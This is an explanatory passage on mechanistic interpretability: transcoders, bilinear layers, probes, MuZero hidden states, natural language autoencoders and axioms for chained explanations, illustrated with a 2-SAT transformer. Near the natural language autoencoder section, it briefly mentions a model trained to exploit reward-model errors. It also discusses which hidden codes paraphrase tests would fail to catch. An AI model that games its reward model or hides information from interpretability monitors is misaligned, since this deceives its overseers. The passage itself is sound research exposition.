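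The same calculation connects a feature to one in a later layer. If z is the earlier feature's activation, d its decoder vector and e the later feature's encoder vector, then the earlier feature contributes

z(d · e)

to the later one. This is the rewriting step from the edge example, where d was (1, 1) for the vertical edge, e was (2, 0), and d · e was 2. Only z depends on the text. The product d · e comes from the weights alone and is the same for every input.

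Researchers can use fixed connections to answer questions that experiments on single inputs leave open. Suppose activation patching shows that, in one sentence, a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. The later feature might respond to surnames in general, or only to Polish ones. With transcoders, the researcher can look at its connections to all the other surname features. Sparse autoencoders don't give fixed connections between features separated by an MLP, because the effect of one feature on the other changes with the input. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives much the same reason for preferring transcoders in models of biological data.

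The rules describe the transcoders, which only approximate the model's own MLPs. When an attention head carries information from one token to another, the contribution also depends on how strongly the head attends to the first token. That varies with the text, so the weights show what the head would pass on, but not when it will do so.

To find out how many features a person can name, Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 random transcoder features and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, without knowing which was which. All came from one layer of the language model Pythia-410M.

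| Rating | Transcoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

With samples this small, the difference between the two methods could easily be chance. A clearer difference is that 16 of the interpretable autoencoder features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the transcoder features.

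### Reading a bilinear layer from its weights

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, made the model's own MLPs easier to read instead of approximating them. An ordinary MLP passes each hidden value through a non-linear function such as a ReLU, which makes it hard to say how two inputs combine. A bilinear layer has no such function. Each hidden value is the product of two weighted sums of the input x:

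(w · x)(v · x).

Multiplying this out gives a sum over pairs of inputs. For any output direction, the whole layer therefore reduces to a table Q, in which each entry gives the strength of one pair:

output = Σ Qij xi xj.

If the inputs have names, a researcher can rewrite Q in terms of them, as with the weights in the edge example. The rewritten layer is exactly equivalent to the original if the named directions account for the whole input.

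A large table is still hard to read, so Pearce and colleagues split Q into its eigenvectors. The output becomes a sum of terms λ(v · x)², where v is now an eigenvector, a pattern in the input, and λ sets how much that pattern raises or lowers the output. Often only a few of these terms contribute much to the output.

They first tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Its input and output are both readable, so the researchers could draw each pattern as a picture. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive patterns match the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions, and the next two match the bottom of the digit. Some negative patterns match features a 5 doesn't have, such as an upward curve at the top right. Keeping only a handful of patterns per digit lowered the accuracy by about 0.01%.

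They then used the patterns to predict how the network would fail. Using only the weights, they calculated faint masks that should make any picture look more like a chosen digit. Adding a mask to test images lowered accuracy much more than adding a scrambled version of it, and the network often answered with the chosen digit.

Their language example is a unit that works like the AND in the edge example. If a and b are the strengths of two features, a bilinear layer can detect the combination by computing ab, which splits into two squares:

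ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)².

If only one feature is present, the two terms cancel. If both are present with strength 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. In a small transformer trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues found an output feature with this structure. One group of its input features makes negative words such as "bad" more likely to come next, and another responds to negations such as "not". Neither group alone has much effect on the output feature, but together they activate it, which makes positive words more likely instead. As in the formula, the output feature has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66).

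The two corresponding patterns don't describe the feature completely. Their prediction had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, or 0.76 when the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues also say they cherry-picked this circuit. More broadly, they found that in three transformers, two patterns were enough to predict most output features with a correlation above 0.75, counting only inputs where the feature was active.

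The method also needs data, because in the language models the named features at both ends of the layer come from sparse autoencoders, which researchers have to train on the model's activations. Because the eigenvectors depend on the choice of output direction, finding them means working backwards from the output. A strictly forward explanation would instead use the table in terms of named inputs. Finally, the model has to have bilinear layers from the start. Pearce and colleagues found that models with these layers perform equally well for the same training time and only slightly worse for the same amount of data, but the method doesn't help with existing models that use other functions.

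### Units with several unrelated meanings

The procedure assumes that each output can have one name, but some neurons, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its feature visualisations show whiskers, fur and shiny bodywork separately, so it isn't responding to something subtle that they have in common. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, and the researcher can't tell which of them the network uses.

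This problem arises one layer after the car detector described earlier. The network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of passing it to another car neuron. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves neurons and works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. A researcher who has named those neurons "dog" would misread every rule that uses them.

One remedy is to name directions instead of neurons. The ten curve neurons are the best-studied family in the network, but *Curve Detectors* noted gaps in the range of orientations they cover. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), an early report, applied sparse autoencoders to these layers. It found more curve detectors, which researchers had missed because they aren't single neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

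### Labels drawn only from the strongest examples

The quickest way to name an output is to look at the inputs that activate it most. For one of the curve detectors, many of those are photographs of clocks, so a researcher who looked only at them might mistake it for a clock detector. Cammarata hand-labelled over 800 images sampled from every level of activation, without seeing how active the neuron was. Images with a clear curve in the right orientation mostly produced high activations, and those with a curve in a very different orientation produced low ones.

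But the neuron is active in only about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata noticed no curve in most of the weakly activating images. When the researchers weighted each image by how strongly it activated the neuron, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise, and a closer look did reveal faint curves in many of the images. Their explanation is plausible, but the name "curve detector" is still much better established for strong activations than for weak ones. The ratings by Dunefsky and colleagues have the same weakness, because they were also based on the examples that activated each feature most.

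Drawn test images can also mislead. A neuron in the layer after the curve detectors responds to drawings of upward curves, but also to curves at two other angles. Photographs show that it detects the round tops of cups and pans seen from the side. A careful researcher uses both drawings and photographs, because each can reveal mistakes that the other misses.

Even a well-founded name can be too coarse. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes several neurons that all detect floppy ears but respond to different degrees of droopiness or length. If we name them all "floppy ear", a later component that treats them differently will seem arbitrary.

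### Early layers that merge tokens into words

Tokens are readable, but they often aren't the units that a language model works with. The tokens "owsky" and "chenko" are pieces of names, and a single piece may give little information about the whole name. Early layers can combine the pieces, typically by using attention to move information from the earlier tokens to the last one.

Suppose a model splits the name "Malinowsky" into "Malin" and "owsky", and a later feature responds to this name but not to other names with the same ending. "owsky" might rank near the top of that feature's token scores, and a researcher might label the feature "Polish surname". The scores leave out the role of "Malin" because they measure only each token's direct effect at its own position.

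In such a case, the researcher has to treat the layers that do the merging as part of the first component and describe their outputs in terms of whole words or phrases. This makes the first explanation harder, because there are far more possible sequences of tokens than tokens, too many to list a score for each. The researcher has to go back to running the model on real text and choose the examples as carefully as for the curve detectors.

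## Giving meaning to learned embeddings

An explanation of the first component leads up to an embedding, and the next explanation needs to know what that embedding stands for. The numbers alone can't settle this, because a model could use very different numbers at the interface and still compute the same function. Let A be any invertible map, which means that a second map, A⁻¹, undoes it exactly. Then

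f2∘f1 = (f2∘A⁻¹)∘(A∘f1).

On the right-hand side, the first component computes its usual embedding and then applies A to it. The second component undoes this change and then computes as before. The embeddings may all be different, but the model's output stays the same for every input.

In the example with the two edges, A could turn each embedding by 90 degrees, so that (p, q) becomes (−q, p):

| | Original | After the turn |
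|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Horizontal edge | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Weights that read the embedding | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Resulting weight for each edge | 2 | 2 |

After the turn, (1, 1) stands for a horizontal edge instead of a vertical one, so a list of what each vector means applies to only one trained model.

A can also stretch the space. Multiplying the second number by 10 gives (1, 10) and (1, −10) for the two edges. These vectors were at right angles and now point in almost opposite directions, but the unit that takes them as input ignores the second number, so its output stays the same. The model's function therefore doesn't determine the angles and distances between embeddings either, although researchers rely on them to find similar vectors.

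Element-wise non-linearities limit this freedom. Suppose the second component starts by applying a ReLU to each number in the embedding. The equation still holds, but A⁻¹ now has to act before the ReLU, as an extra step that the architecture doesn't have. In general, the only linear changes that need no extra step are those that reorder the numbers or multiply them by positive constants. This gives us more reason to interpret neurons individually. The limit hardly applies to a transformer's residual stream, because layers read from it and write to it through matrices, which can absorb almost any rotation.

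So the meaning has to come from something a person can read outside the interface. Researchers can look at the inputs that lead to an embedding, look at the outputs that follow from it, or supply labels during training.

### MuZero's hidden state

The hidden state in MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is a good example of an interface that training only loosely constrains. MuZero has three networks. The representation network turns an observation, such as a board position, into a hidden state. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a move, and computes the next hidden state and a reward. The prediction network takes a hidden state and computes a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a value, which estimates how well the game will go. To choose a move, MuZero searches a tree of possible continuations, using the dynamics network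 in place of the game's rules. Training compares the rewards, values and policies with their targets, but it doesn't compare the hidden states with the board.

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) examined what such training produces in MountainCar, a simple task in which a car has to get up a hill. Position and velocity describe the car completely, but MuZero's hidden state had four numbers, shown in three-dimensional plots. The hidden states largely preserved the arrangement of positions and velocities, but bent and stretched it in a way that grouped states of similar value together. The four numbers also clustered near 0 and 1 because MuZero rescales each hidden state so that its smallest number is 0 and its largest is 1.

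They then computed the hidden states for one successful drive in two ways. First, the representation network encoded every real observation. Then it encoded only the first observation, and the dynamics network computed the later hidden states from the car's actions. The two sequences represent the same drive but lay in different regions of the space, and this happened repeatedly in other experiments. The training objective does not require them to match. A researcher who learns to read hidden states from real observations may therefore be unable to read the ones that the dynamics network computes, even though the prediction network uses both kinds.

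He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether the simulated hidden states at least lead to the right rewards. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Starting from a real state, they fed a series of actions to the dynamics network, added up the predicted rewards, and compared the sum with the total reward from the same actions in the real game.

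The error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest horizon the researchers tried, which was ten steps in the first two games and five in Breakout. It grew even when the actions came from the agent's own policy, which had also produced its training data. The researchers also tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other games, and found that the less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error. When the search explored without guidance from the policy, it worked to some degree in Cart Pole and failed completely in the other two games.

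A hidden state several steps into a simulation therefore represents the situation after the simulated moves only approximately, and does so best when the moves are ones MuZero would normally make.

### Decoding hidden states into pictures

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) made the hidden states visible by retraining MuZero with a decoder that redraws the observation, like the driving agent's. They trained it on Go on a small board, Gomoku (five in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The new training objective compares the redrawn observation with the real one, for encoded states and for states up to five simulated steps later. For the Atari games, they also added a term that pulls encoded and simulated states together, one of the two remedies that de Vries and colleagues had proposed. The decoder had little overall effect on how well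 MuZero played.

In the board games, the decoder redrew familiar positions accurately. The boards stayed clear for a few simulated moves but were blurry after 20. The Atari pictures were less accurate from the start and got worse faster. Scores, paddles and ghosts blurred. Once a simulation ran well past the five steps used in training, the redrawn games differed more and more from the real ones.

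MuZero's search trees in Gomoku contain many states that can't occur in a real game, such as those reached by placing a stone on an occupied point or continuing to play after someone has won. The redrawn boards for these states are blurry, but the predicted values stay accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. By then the hidden state has lost most of the information about the board, though it still contains the result.

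This helps explain how MuZero plays so well with inaccurate simulations. The search averages many values and doesn't use pictures. In Go, the average over 15 or 30 simulated steps was much closer to the truth than single values were, probably because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. This has a limit, since agents in Breakout and Ms. Pacman played worse when the search ran thousands of simulations per move.

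A decoder can also leave out objects that are represented in the embedding. In Breakout, it failed to redraw the ball even without any simulated steps. But the agent scored about 359 points, which would hardly be possible without information about the ball, and everything it uses to choose its moves passes through the hidden state. The most likely explanation is that the ball covers very few pixels, so the decoder's training hardly penalised leaving it out. A decoder can make the opposite error too, by learning what a game usually looks like and filling in details that the embedding doesn't contain.

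The results also apply only to the retrained networks, because the decoder's objective also changes the hidden states. When Guei and colleagues gave this objective less weight in Breakout, most of the pictures were wrong, but the game scores showed no clear trend. Either the decoder had learned too little or the hidden states contained less of the picture. In both cases, the network could play well without hidden states that the decoder could turn into correct pictures.

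### Naming a vector by its neighbours

*Prompt Waywardness* (2021) gives a reason to distrust naming an unknown vector in a language model after the token with the nearest embedding in the model's lookup table. It concerns continuous prompts, which are vectors that take the place of written instructions. Training adjusts them until the model does a task well, and people then try to read them by looking up the nearest words.

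The paper hypothesizes that for any text, there is a continuous prompt whose nearest words are exactly that text and which does the task almost as well as the best prompt. For example, the nearest words to a prompt that makes a model sort film reviews into positive and negative could be instructions for baking bread. Training from different random starting points also gives different prompts, whose nearest words often seem irrelevant.

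A likely reason is that a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions has room near any word for vectors with quite different effects. The freedom to apply A can't be the cause, because the lookup table fixes the coordinates here.

The same question arises for vision-language models. Many of them connect an image encoder to an existing language model by mapping pieces of the image to vectors, called visual tokens, which the language model processes like words. *LatentLens* (2026) also names these by their nearest neighbours, but it compares them with vectors that the language model computed for full sentences, not with the lookup table. In 15 models, this made most visual tokens interpretable at every layer, many more than the logit lens did.

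Vectors from real sentences are better candidates because the model has already processed them in context, as it has a visual token halfway through its layers. But *LatentLens* still relies on distance. Even if a visual token is close to the vector for "dog" in a sentence about a park, later layers may not process the two in the same way. Researchers could test this with activation patching.

### Probes and control tasks

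Probes don't have the coordinate problem, because training fits them to whatever coordinates the model uses. For the two edges, a linear probe can compute the strength of the vertical edge as (p + q)/2. A probe trained after the 90-degree turn would learn (q − p)/2 instead and give the same answers.

A probe with many parameters can predict a property that the model never worked out, either by memorising the answers or by calculating the property itself. Researchers can check for memorisation with a control task. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech. For the control task, the researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random category, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't have learned these categories, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them.

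The gap between a probe's accuracy on the real categories and its accuracy on the random ones is more informative than either accuracy alone. Scores of 97% on the real categories and 92% on the random ones are weak evidence, while 95% and 60% are much better evidence. Training the same probe on the raw input also helps. If it does equally well there, the embedding has not made the property any easier to find.

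Zhang, in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied probes to IRIS and DIAMOND, two models that learned to simulate Breakout and Pong. Linear probes recovered object positions and the score. More flexible probes did only marginally better, so the models seem to represent this information almost linearly. Zhang then shifted the hidden states along the directions the probes found, and the models' predictions changed in a correlated way.

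The last experiment links the directions to the models' behaviour, which probe accuracy alone cannot do, but the link is a correlation and therefore fairly loose. Shifting a hidden state can also alter other properties whose directions overlap with the probe's, so the prediction might change because of those properties instead. Probes are also limited to properties that someone has thought of and labelled.

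### Directions that depend on the data

Sparse autoencoders find directions without labels, on the assumption that only a few are active at a time. If most pictures contain just one of the two edges, the embeddings lie along two lines, and a sparse autoencoder can find both however the space is rotated. If the edges always appear together with equal strength, all the embeddings lie along (1, 0), and the autoencoder needs only one direction to represent them. The researcher would then name that direction "edges" without realizing that the first component can represent the two edges separately.

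So the directions depend on the training data as well as on the model. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) argues more generally that activations can be split up in infinitely many ways, and that no method can pick the right one afterwards without strong assumptions. The company builds models with labelled concepts, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the objection follows from the argument about A. Sparsity is one of these strong assumptions, and whether it is a good one depends on the model.

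### Putting activations into words

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to describe activations directly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) replaces a few tokens in a prompt with activation vectors, then adds their layer number and a plain-language question. Training uses questions with known answers, such as which words came just before or after, or what instructions the model had received. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also trains models to describe features. For example, "city names" is a good description of a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris".

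Most of these methods use a model to explain its own activations, because another model would use different coordinates. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) instead uses a small adapter for each model and layer to convert activations into vectors that one shared model can read. The adapter serves as A in the equation. The paper's tests suggest that the adapter supplies the factual content of the descriptions, while further training of the shared model mainly improves how it carries out the task.

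A language model can produce a convincing description by guessing, because much of what an activation contains is obvious from the text that produced it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared descriptions based on activations with answers based on the original text alone. On some tasks from earlier work, the activations seemed to add nothing. Tasks where the activations add nothing can't show that a method reads the interface.

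Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for questions with known answers. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short text. Another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a vector. Training makes the squared distance

‖h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))‖²

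as small as possible. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. Before this, both models learn from summaries that Claude has written of the text up to the relevant token. This first stage typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the second raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Text can score well on this measure without being true. If the verbaliser wrote "cat" for every dog and "dog" for every cat, and the reconstructor learned to reverse the swap, the reconstruction would be just as good. The swap plays the same role as A in the earlier equation, but acts on words. Claude's summaries link the words to their ordinary meanings at the start, but further training can weaken that link.

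*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a test of this on a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. One autoencoder started from ordinary summaries, and another from descriptions that Claude had been told to make false. Claude then judged whether the resulting claims were true of the text:

| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the first stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
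| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the first stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false descriptions reconstructed the activations almost as well as the other one, although nearly everything in its descriptions was false. This may be partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. Another autoencoder, trained only on the paragraph about the last token, reached 0.67. Training did remove text that took up space without helping the reconstruction. When every initial description ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps.

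Larger models give better descriptions. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, but only 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. They also tested whether the descriptions contained a hidden code by paraphrasing them, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. This rules out a code that depends on exact wording, but these tests would miss one that consistently swapped "cat" and "dog".

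Their best evidence comes from editing the descriptions. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced everything about the rabbit with matching words about a mouse, turned both descriptions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

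That edit could have just made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often than before, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. Since neither word favours odd numbers by itself, the description had probably captured something the model used to choose. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same kind of autoencoder to differences between activations.

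Descriptions in words can also express ideas that a list of features lacks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The natural language autoencoder, trained on the same kind of text, produced descriptions that named the underlying idea of reward-model bias, but only at a layer near the middle of the model. At a later layer, its descriptions mentioned only the individual habits.

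### Meaning from effects and beliefs

A researcher can also name a direction by what it does to the output. Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, splits its embedding into about 33,000 concepts with labels from training, about 100,000 discovered without labels, and a residual for everything else. Guide Labs labels a discovered concept by looking at which output tokens the concept makes more likely. One concept promotes British spellings, and another promotes words for "you" in six languages. The same procedure gave no clear pattern for random neurons in three ordinary models.

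Single neurons are a weak baseline, since many of them have several meanings. On the company's own measure of coherence, the discovered concepts mostly scored 0.20 to 0.30 and the labelled ones 0.35 to 0.45. A more basic limitation is that the promoted tokens show what a concept leads to, but not what activates it. A concept that promotes British spellings might respond to earlier British spellings, to the name of a British newspaper or to an explicit request. Like the logit lens, the method is also less reliable in early layers.

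*Translating Neuralese* (2017) studies artificial agents that learn to cooperate by sending each other vectors. It translates a vector into the human message that would give a listener the same beliefs about the sender's situation, so the translation depends on both the sender and the listener.

Suppose an agent sees a left bend, a right bend or a straight road, all equally often, and sends the vector m only at left bends. At either bend, people say "bend" 70% of the time and name the direction, "left" or "right", the other 30%. A translator that picks what people most often say when the agent sends m would choose "bend". But someone who hears "bend" still has to guess between left and right, while m and "left" both identify the left bend with certainty. Matching the beliefs that messages give a listener therefore produces the better translation, "left".

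The method doesn't depend on the coordinates, because only the situations in which the agent sends m affect the result. In the paper's experiments, it recovered the content of the vectors better than a conventional translation method and helped people and agents work together. The paper suggests treating any encoder and decoder as a sender and a listener, which would cover many interfaces inside a model. But the method chooses from a fixed list of messages, so it can't build a new phrase for a vector that combines several facts. It also uses the beliefs that an ideal listener should have, while the next component may use only part of the information in the vector.

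### Interfaces with built-in labels

The remaining option is to train the model to have a readable interface. In a concept bottleneck model, the first component predicts a list of named properties, which are the second component's only input. A bird classifier might estimate wing colour and beak shape, then use these to predict the species. The labels remove most of the freedom to apply A, because each number has to match its own label.

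Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, define a similar goal for models that simulate a physical system. There has to be a map ν from the model's embedding z to physical variables such as position and speed, and it has to satisfy

ν(dyn(z)) = dynphys(ν(z)).

Here dyn is the model's simulation step and dynphys is the true physical one. Simulating first and then translating should give the same result as translating first and then applying the laws of physics. The blurred boards and games from MuZero fail much the same condition, and the failures got worse with each simulated step.

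Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, tried to build such models from camera images of Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and a small self-driving car. Exact labels are hard to get outside a simulator, so they trained with rough ranges for each variable, like those a radar or GPS might provide. They also replaced the usual dynamics network with known equations of motion, so training only has to find constants such as the pole's mass.

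In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the constants came out close to the true ones. This supports the intended reading of the embedding, since the equations would probably need different constants if "position" meant something else. The car's true constants were unknown, but the models predicted its movements over 30 steps better than several alternatives. However, the rough labels were exact values with added noise, so real sensors with systematic errors would be a harder test.

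The main weakness of built-in labels is leakage, where a named value also carries information that its name doesn't mention. Suppose the first component of a bird classifier should output a high number whenever the wings are brown. It could output 0.93 for one species and 0.97 for another whose wings are equally brown. Both outputs count as correct, but the second component can use the difference to tell the species apart. If the two components train together, optimizing the final answer encourages the first to encode extra information this way. Rounding each value to 0 or 1 removes these small differences but can make the classifier less accurate. Training the first component alone removes the incentive, but the second may still learn to use accidental differences.

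One way to detect leakage is to change something that should not affect a named value. Peper and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose physical variables should stay the same when the image gets brighter. If the value for the car's position changes with the brightness, it contains information about more than position.

Many designs also have an unlabelled part, because named properties rarely capture everything the model needs. In Steerling-8B this part is the residual, and in one design by Mao and colleagues it is a set of numbers for the visual details needed to redraw the image. The unlabelled part could also contain a copy of a labelled property, and a later component that reads both parts could use that copy instead of the labelled value. An explanation based on the labels would then be wrong even though the labels were correct. Researchers can look for such a copy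 by training a probe on the unlabelled part, then change only the labelled value to see whether the output changes.

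## How earlier explanations constrain later ones

Once a researcher has named the values at an interface, the explanation of the next component has to start from those names. It only has to cover the values the earlier component can produce, which may be a small part of the inputs the next component could take.

In the example with the two edges, the embedding is (a + b, a − b), where a and b are the strengths of the vertical and the horizontal edge. These strengths can't be negative. Suppose the second component has another unit, with weights (−1, 1), no bias and a ReLU. On its own, this unit looks like a detector for embeddings whose second number is larger than the first. But on real pictures it computes

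ReLU(−(a + b) + (a − b)) = ReLU(−2b) = 0.

The unit is never active, so the explanation can leave it out. A researcher who tested it on arbitrary pairs of numbers could spend a long time describing behavior that never occurs when the model runs.

The first component also limits what the second can tell apart. If two inputs x and x′ lead to the same embedding, they also lead to the same output:

if f1(x) = f1(x′), then f2(f1(x)) = f2(f1(x′)).

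Suppose a researcher has concluded that the driving agent's z contains only the bend of the road and the position of the car. If the agent then steers differently on light and dark grass, with the bend and the position unchanged, the explanation of the vision component is incomplete. In a strict chain, the shade of the grass can only have reached the controller through z, so the researcher has to go back and add it to the explanation of vision. (The real controller also takes in h, so the researcher would have to rule out that route first.)

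A later component can ignore information that it receives, so explaining the earlier components doesn't establish which information it uses. Knowing a component's input and output also doesn't determine how it calculates one from the other. For example, if a component receives a list of numbers and outputs the same numbers from smallest to largest, it must sort them, but it could use any of many sorting methods.

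### Four tests for a chain of explanations

Palumbo and colleagues turn these ideas into tests. They treat the explanation as a program with one step for each component, so a model f3∘f2∘f1 has an explanation h3∘h2∘h1. The model works with vectors and the explanation with human-readable symbols, so each interface needs two translations. An abstraction map, α, turns the model's vector into a symbol, much as a probe does. A concretisation map, γ, turns a symbol back into a vector. Both maps come from abstract interpretation, a way of analysing computer programs by tracking approximate descriptions of their values.

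For the edges, α1 could turn (1, 1) into "vertical edge only", and γ1 could turn that back into (1, 1). The two maps don't have to undo each other exactly. A high-contrast vertical edge gives (1.6, 1.6), which α1 also turns into "vertical edge only", but γ1 then returns (1, 1), so the contrast is lost.

An explanation has to satisfy four axioms. In the table, s = α0(x) is the input in readable form, v1 and v2 are the model's true values at the interfaces, and ε is the error rate. The formulas are for the second of three components, and the same conditions apply to the others.

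| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | Pr[α2(v2) = h2(h1(s))] ≥ 1 − ε | The explanation, run from the input onward, predicts the model's value at the interface |
| 2. Component equivalence | Pr[α2(v2) = h2(α1(v1))] ≥ 1 − ε | One step of the explanation, given the model's true value as input, predicts the component's output |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | Pr[f(x) = f3(γ2(h2(h1(s))))] ≥ 1 − ε | The model gives the same answer when the explanation replaces every component up to the interface |
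| 4. Component replaceability | Pr[f(x) = f3(γ2(h2(α1(v1))))] ≥ 1 − ε | The model gives the same answer when the explanation replaces this one component |

Axioms 2 and 4 start from the model's true v1, so a mistake in h1 doesn't count against h2. A mistake in α1 does, because h2 then receives the wrong description of its input. Under Axioms 1 and 3, each step receives whatever the earlier steps produced, so errors can accumulate, and a chain that does well on every component separately can still do badly as a whole.

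The high-contrast edge shows why equivalence and replaceability are different requirements. The explanation's symbol, "vertical edge only", matches the model's vector under α1, so the picture passes Axiom 1 at the first interface. But the unit that detects both edges computes ReLU(2p − 3), where p is the first number in the embedding, and this gives 0.2 for the true vector and 0 for the one from γ1. If the model's answer depends on whether this unit is active, replacing the true vector with the one from γ1 changes the answer, and the picture fails Axiom 3.

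The equalities must be exact, so the axioms need discrete values, such as the model's top answer instead of its scores. To estimate ε, a researcher runs the test on many inputs, which don't need labels, and counts the failures. Palumbo and colleagues always report the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, so the error rates below are slightly pessimistic.

The paper presents the four axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. For example, they don't test whether a person can understand h. The paper also proposes two stricter axioms as goals for future work. These require that a compiler could turn the explanation back into a network with the same architecture or even the same parameters. The handwritten curve detectors for InceptionV1 came fairly close to meeting the weaker one, since researchers filled in the weights of an empty network from their explanation.

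### A first block that parses clauses

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a small transformer that they had trained to solve a logic problem called 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as

(x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2).

Each clause contains two literals, which are variables or their negations, and holds if at least one literal is true. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause hold. For example, setting x0 to true and the other two variables to false satisfies the formula above.

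The transformer's input is a formula with ten clauses and up to five variables. Each clause is four tokens: an opening bracket, two literals and a closing bracket. A colon follows the last clause, and at that position the model predicts a token for "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". It was right on 99.76% of test formulas. The model has two blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP. For the explanation, the researchers divided the model into three components: the first block, the second block up to the hidden neurons of its MLP, and everything after those neurons.

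In the first block, the second literal of each clause attends mainly to itself and to the literal just before it, so its position receives information about the entire clause. The researchers used the weights to calculate the smallest share of attention that could stay inside the clause for any possible formula. This share was above half for every clause except the first, where the remaining attention goes to the opening bracket, which contains no useful information. They concluded that the first block is a parser that turns the sequence of tokens into a list of ten clauses. They didn't analyse the block's MLP because they didn't need it to identify what the block does.

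Both α1 and γ1 use a typical vector for each possible clause, computed by running the first block with its attention restricted to that clause and averaging the result over the ten places where the clause could appear. α1 compares the model's vector at each second literal with these typical vectors and chooses the most similar one. In the other direction, γ1 puts the typical vectors at the second literals and an average vector everywhere else.

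The parser recovered every clause in all 80,000 test formulas. This gives an error bound of 0.0000374, about 3 divided by 80,000, so only a larger test could have made it smaller. Replacing the whole block with the parser and γ1 was less successful, with a bound of 0.0418. In about 4% of formulas, then, the second block didn't reach its usual answer from just the list of clauses and their typical vectors.

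### A second block that tries assignments

The second block receives a list of clauses and determines whether the model answers "satisfiable", so it has to decide satisfiability. The explanation of the first block and the known output are enough to establish this without examining the second block's weights, but they don't show how the block decides. It could use a fast 2-SAT algorithm that also works for large formulas, or it could try every assignment, since five variables have only 32.

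The first explanation also let the researchers describe the second block's behaviour on 100 possible pairs of literals instead of on every vector of 128 numbers. With the typical vectors as input, each attention head gives each clause a fixed score, so the input to a neuron in the MLP depends only on how often each clause occurs in the formula.

A neuron can use these counts to test an assignment. An assignment satisfies the formula if it makes none of the clauses false. Let k be the number of clauses that it does make false, and suppose a neuron computes

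ReLU(1 − 2k).

The neuron outputs 1 if k is 0, and 0 otherwise. Palumbo and colleagues show that the block's architecture allows neurons of this general kind, though the real ones are less tidy.

The researchers worked back from the output to find the neurons that matter. The attention layer's direct effect on the score for "satisfiable" is always negative and varies little, so a "satisfiable" answer has to come from the MLP. Only 34 of the MLP's 512 hidden neurons have a noticeable effect, and all of them raise the score. A neuron's average activation depends heavily on which assignments satisfy the formula. This suggested that the network tries assignments one by one or in small groups.

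The researchers wrote two explanations of these neurons. In the simpler one, each neuron has a list of one to three assignments and is active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses small decision trees, which also allow exceptions. For example, let TTFFF be the assignment that makes x0 and x1 true and the other variables false. In the simpler explanation, neuron 36 is active whenever TTFFF satisfies the formula. Its decision tree adds the condition that FTFTF does not satisfy the formula.

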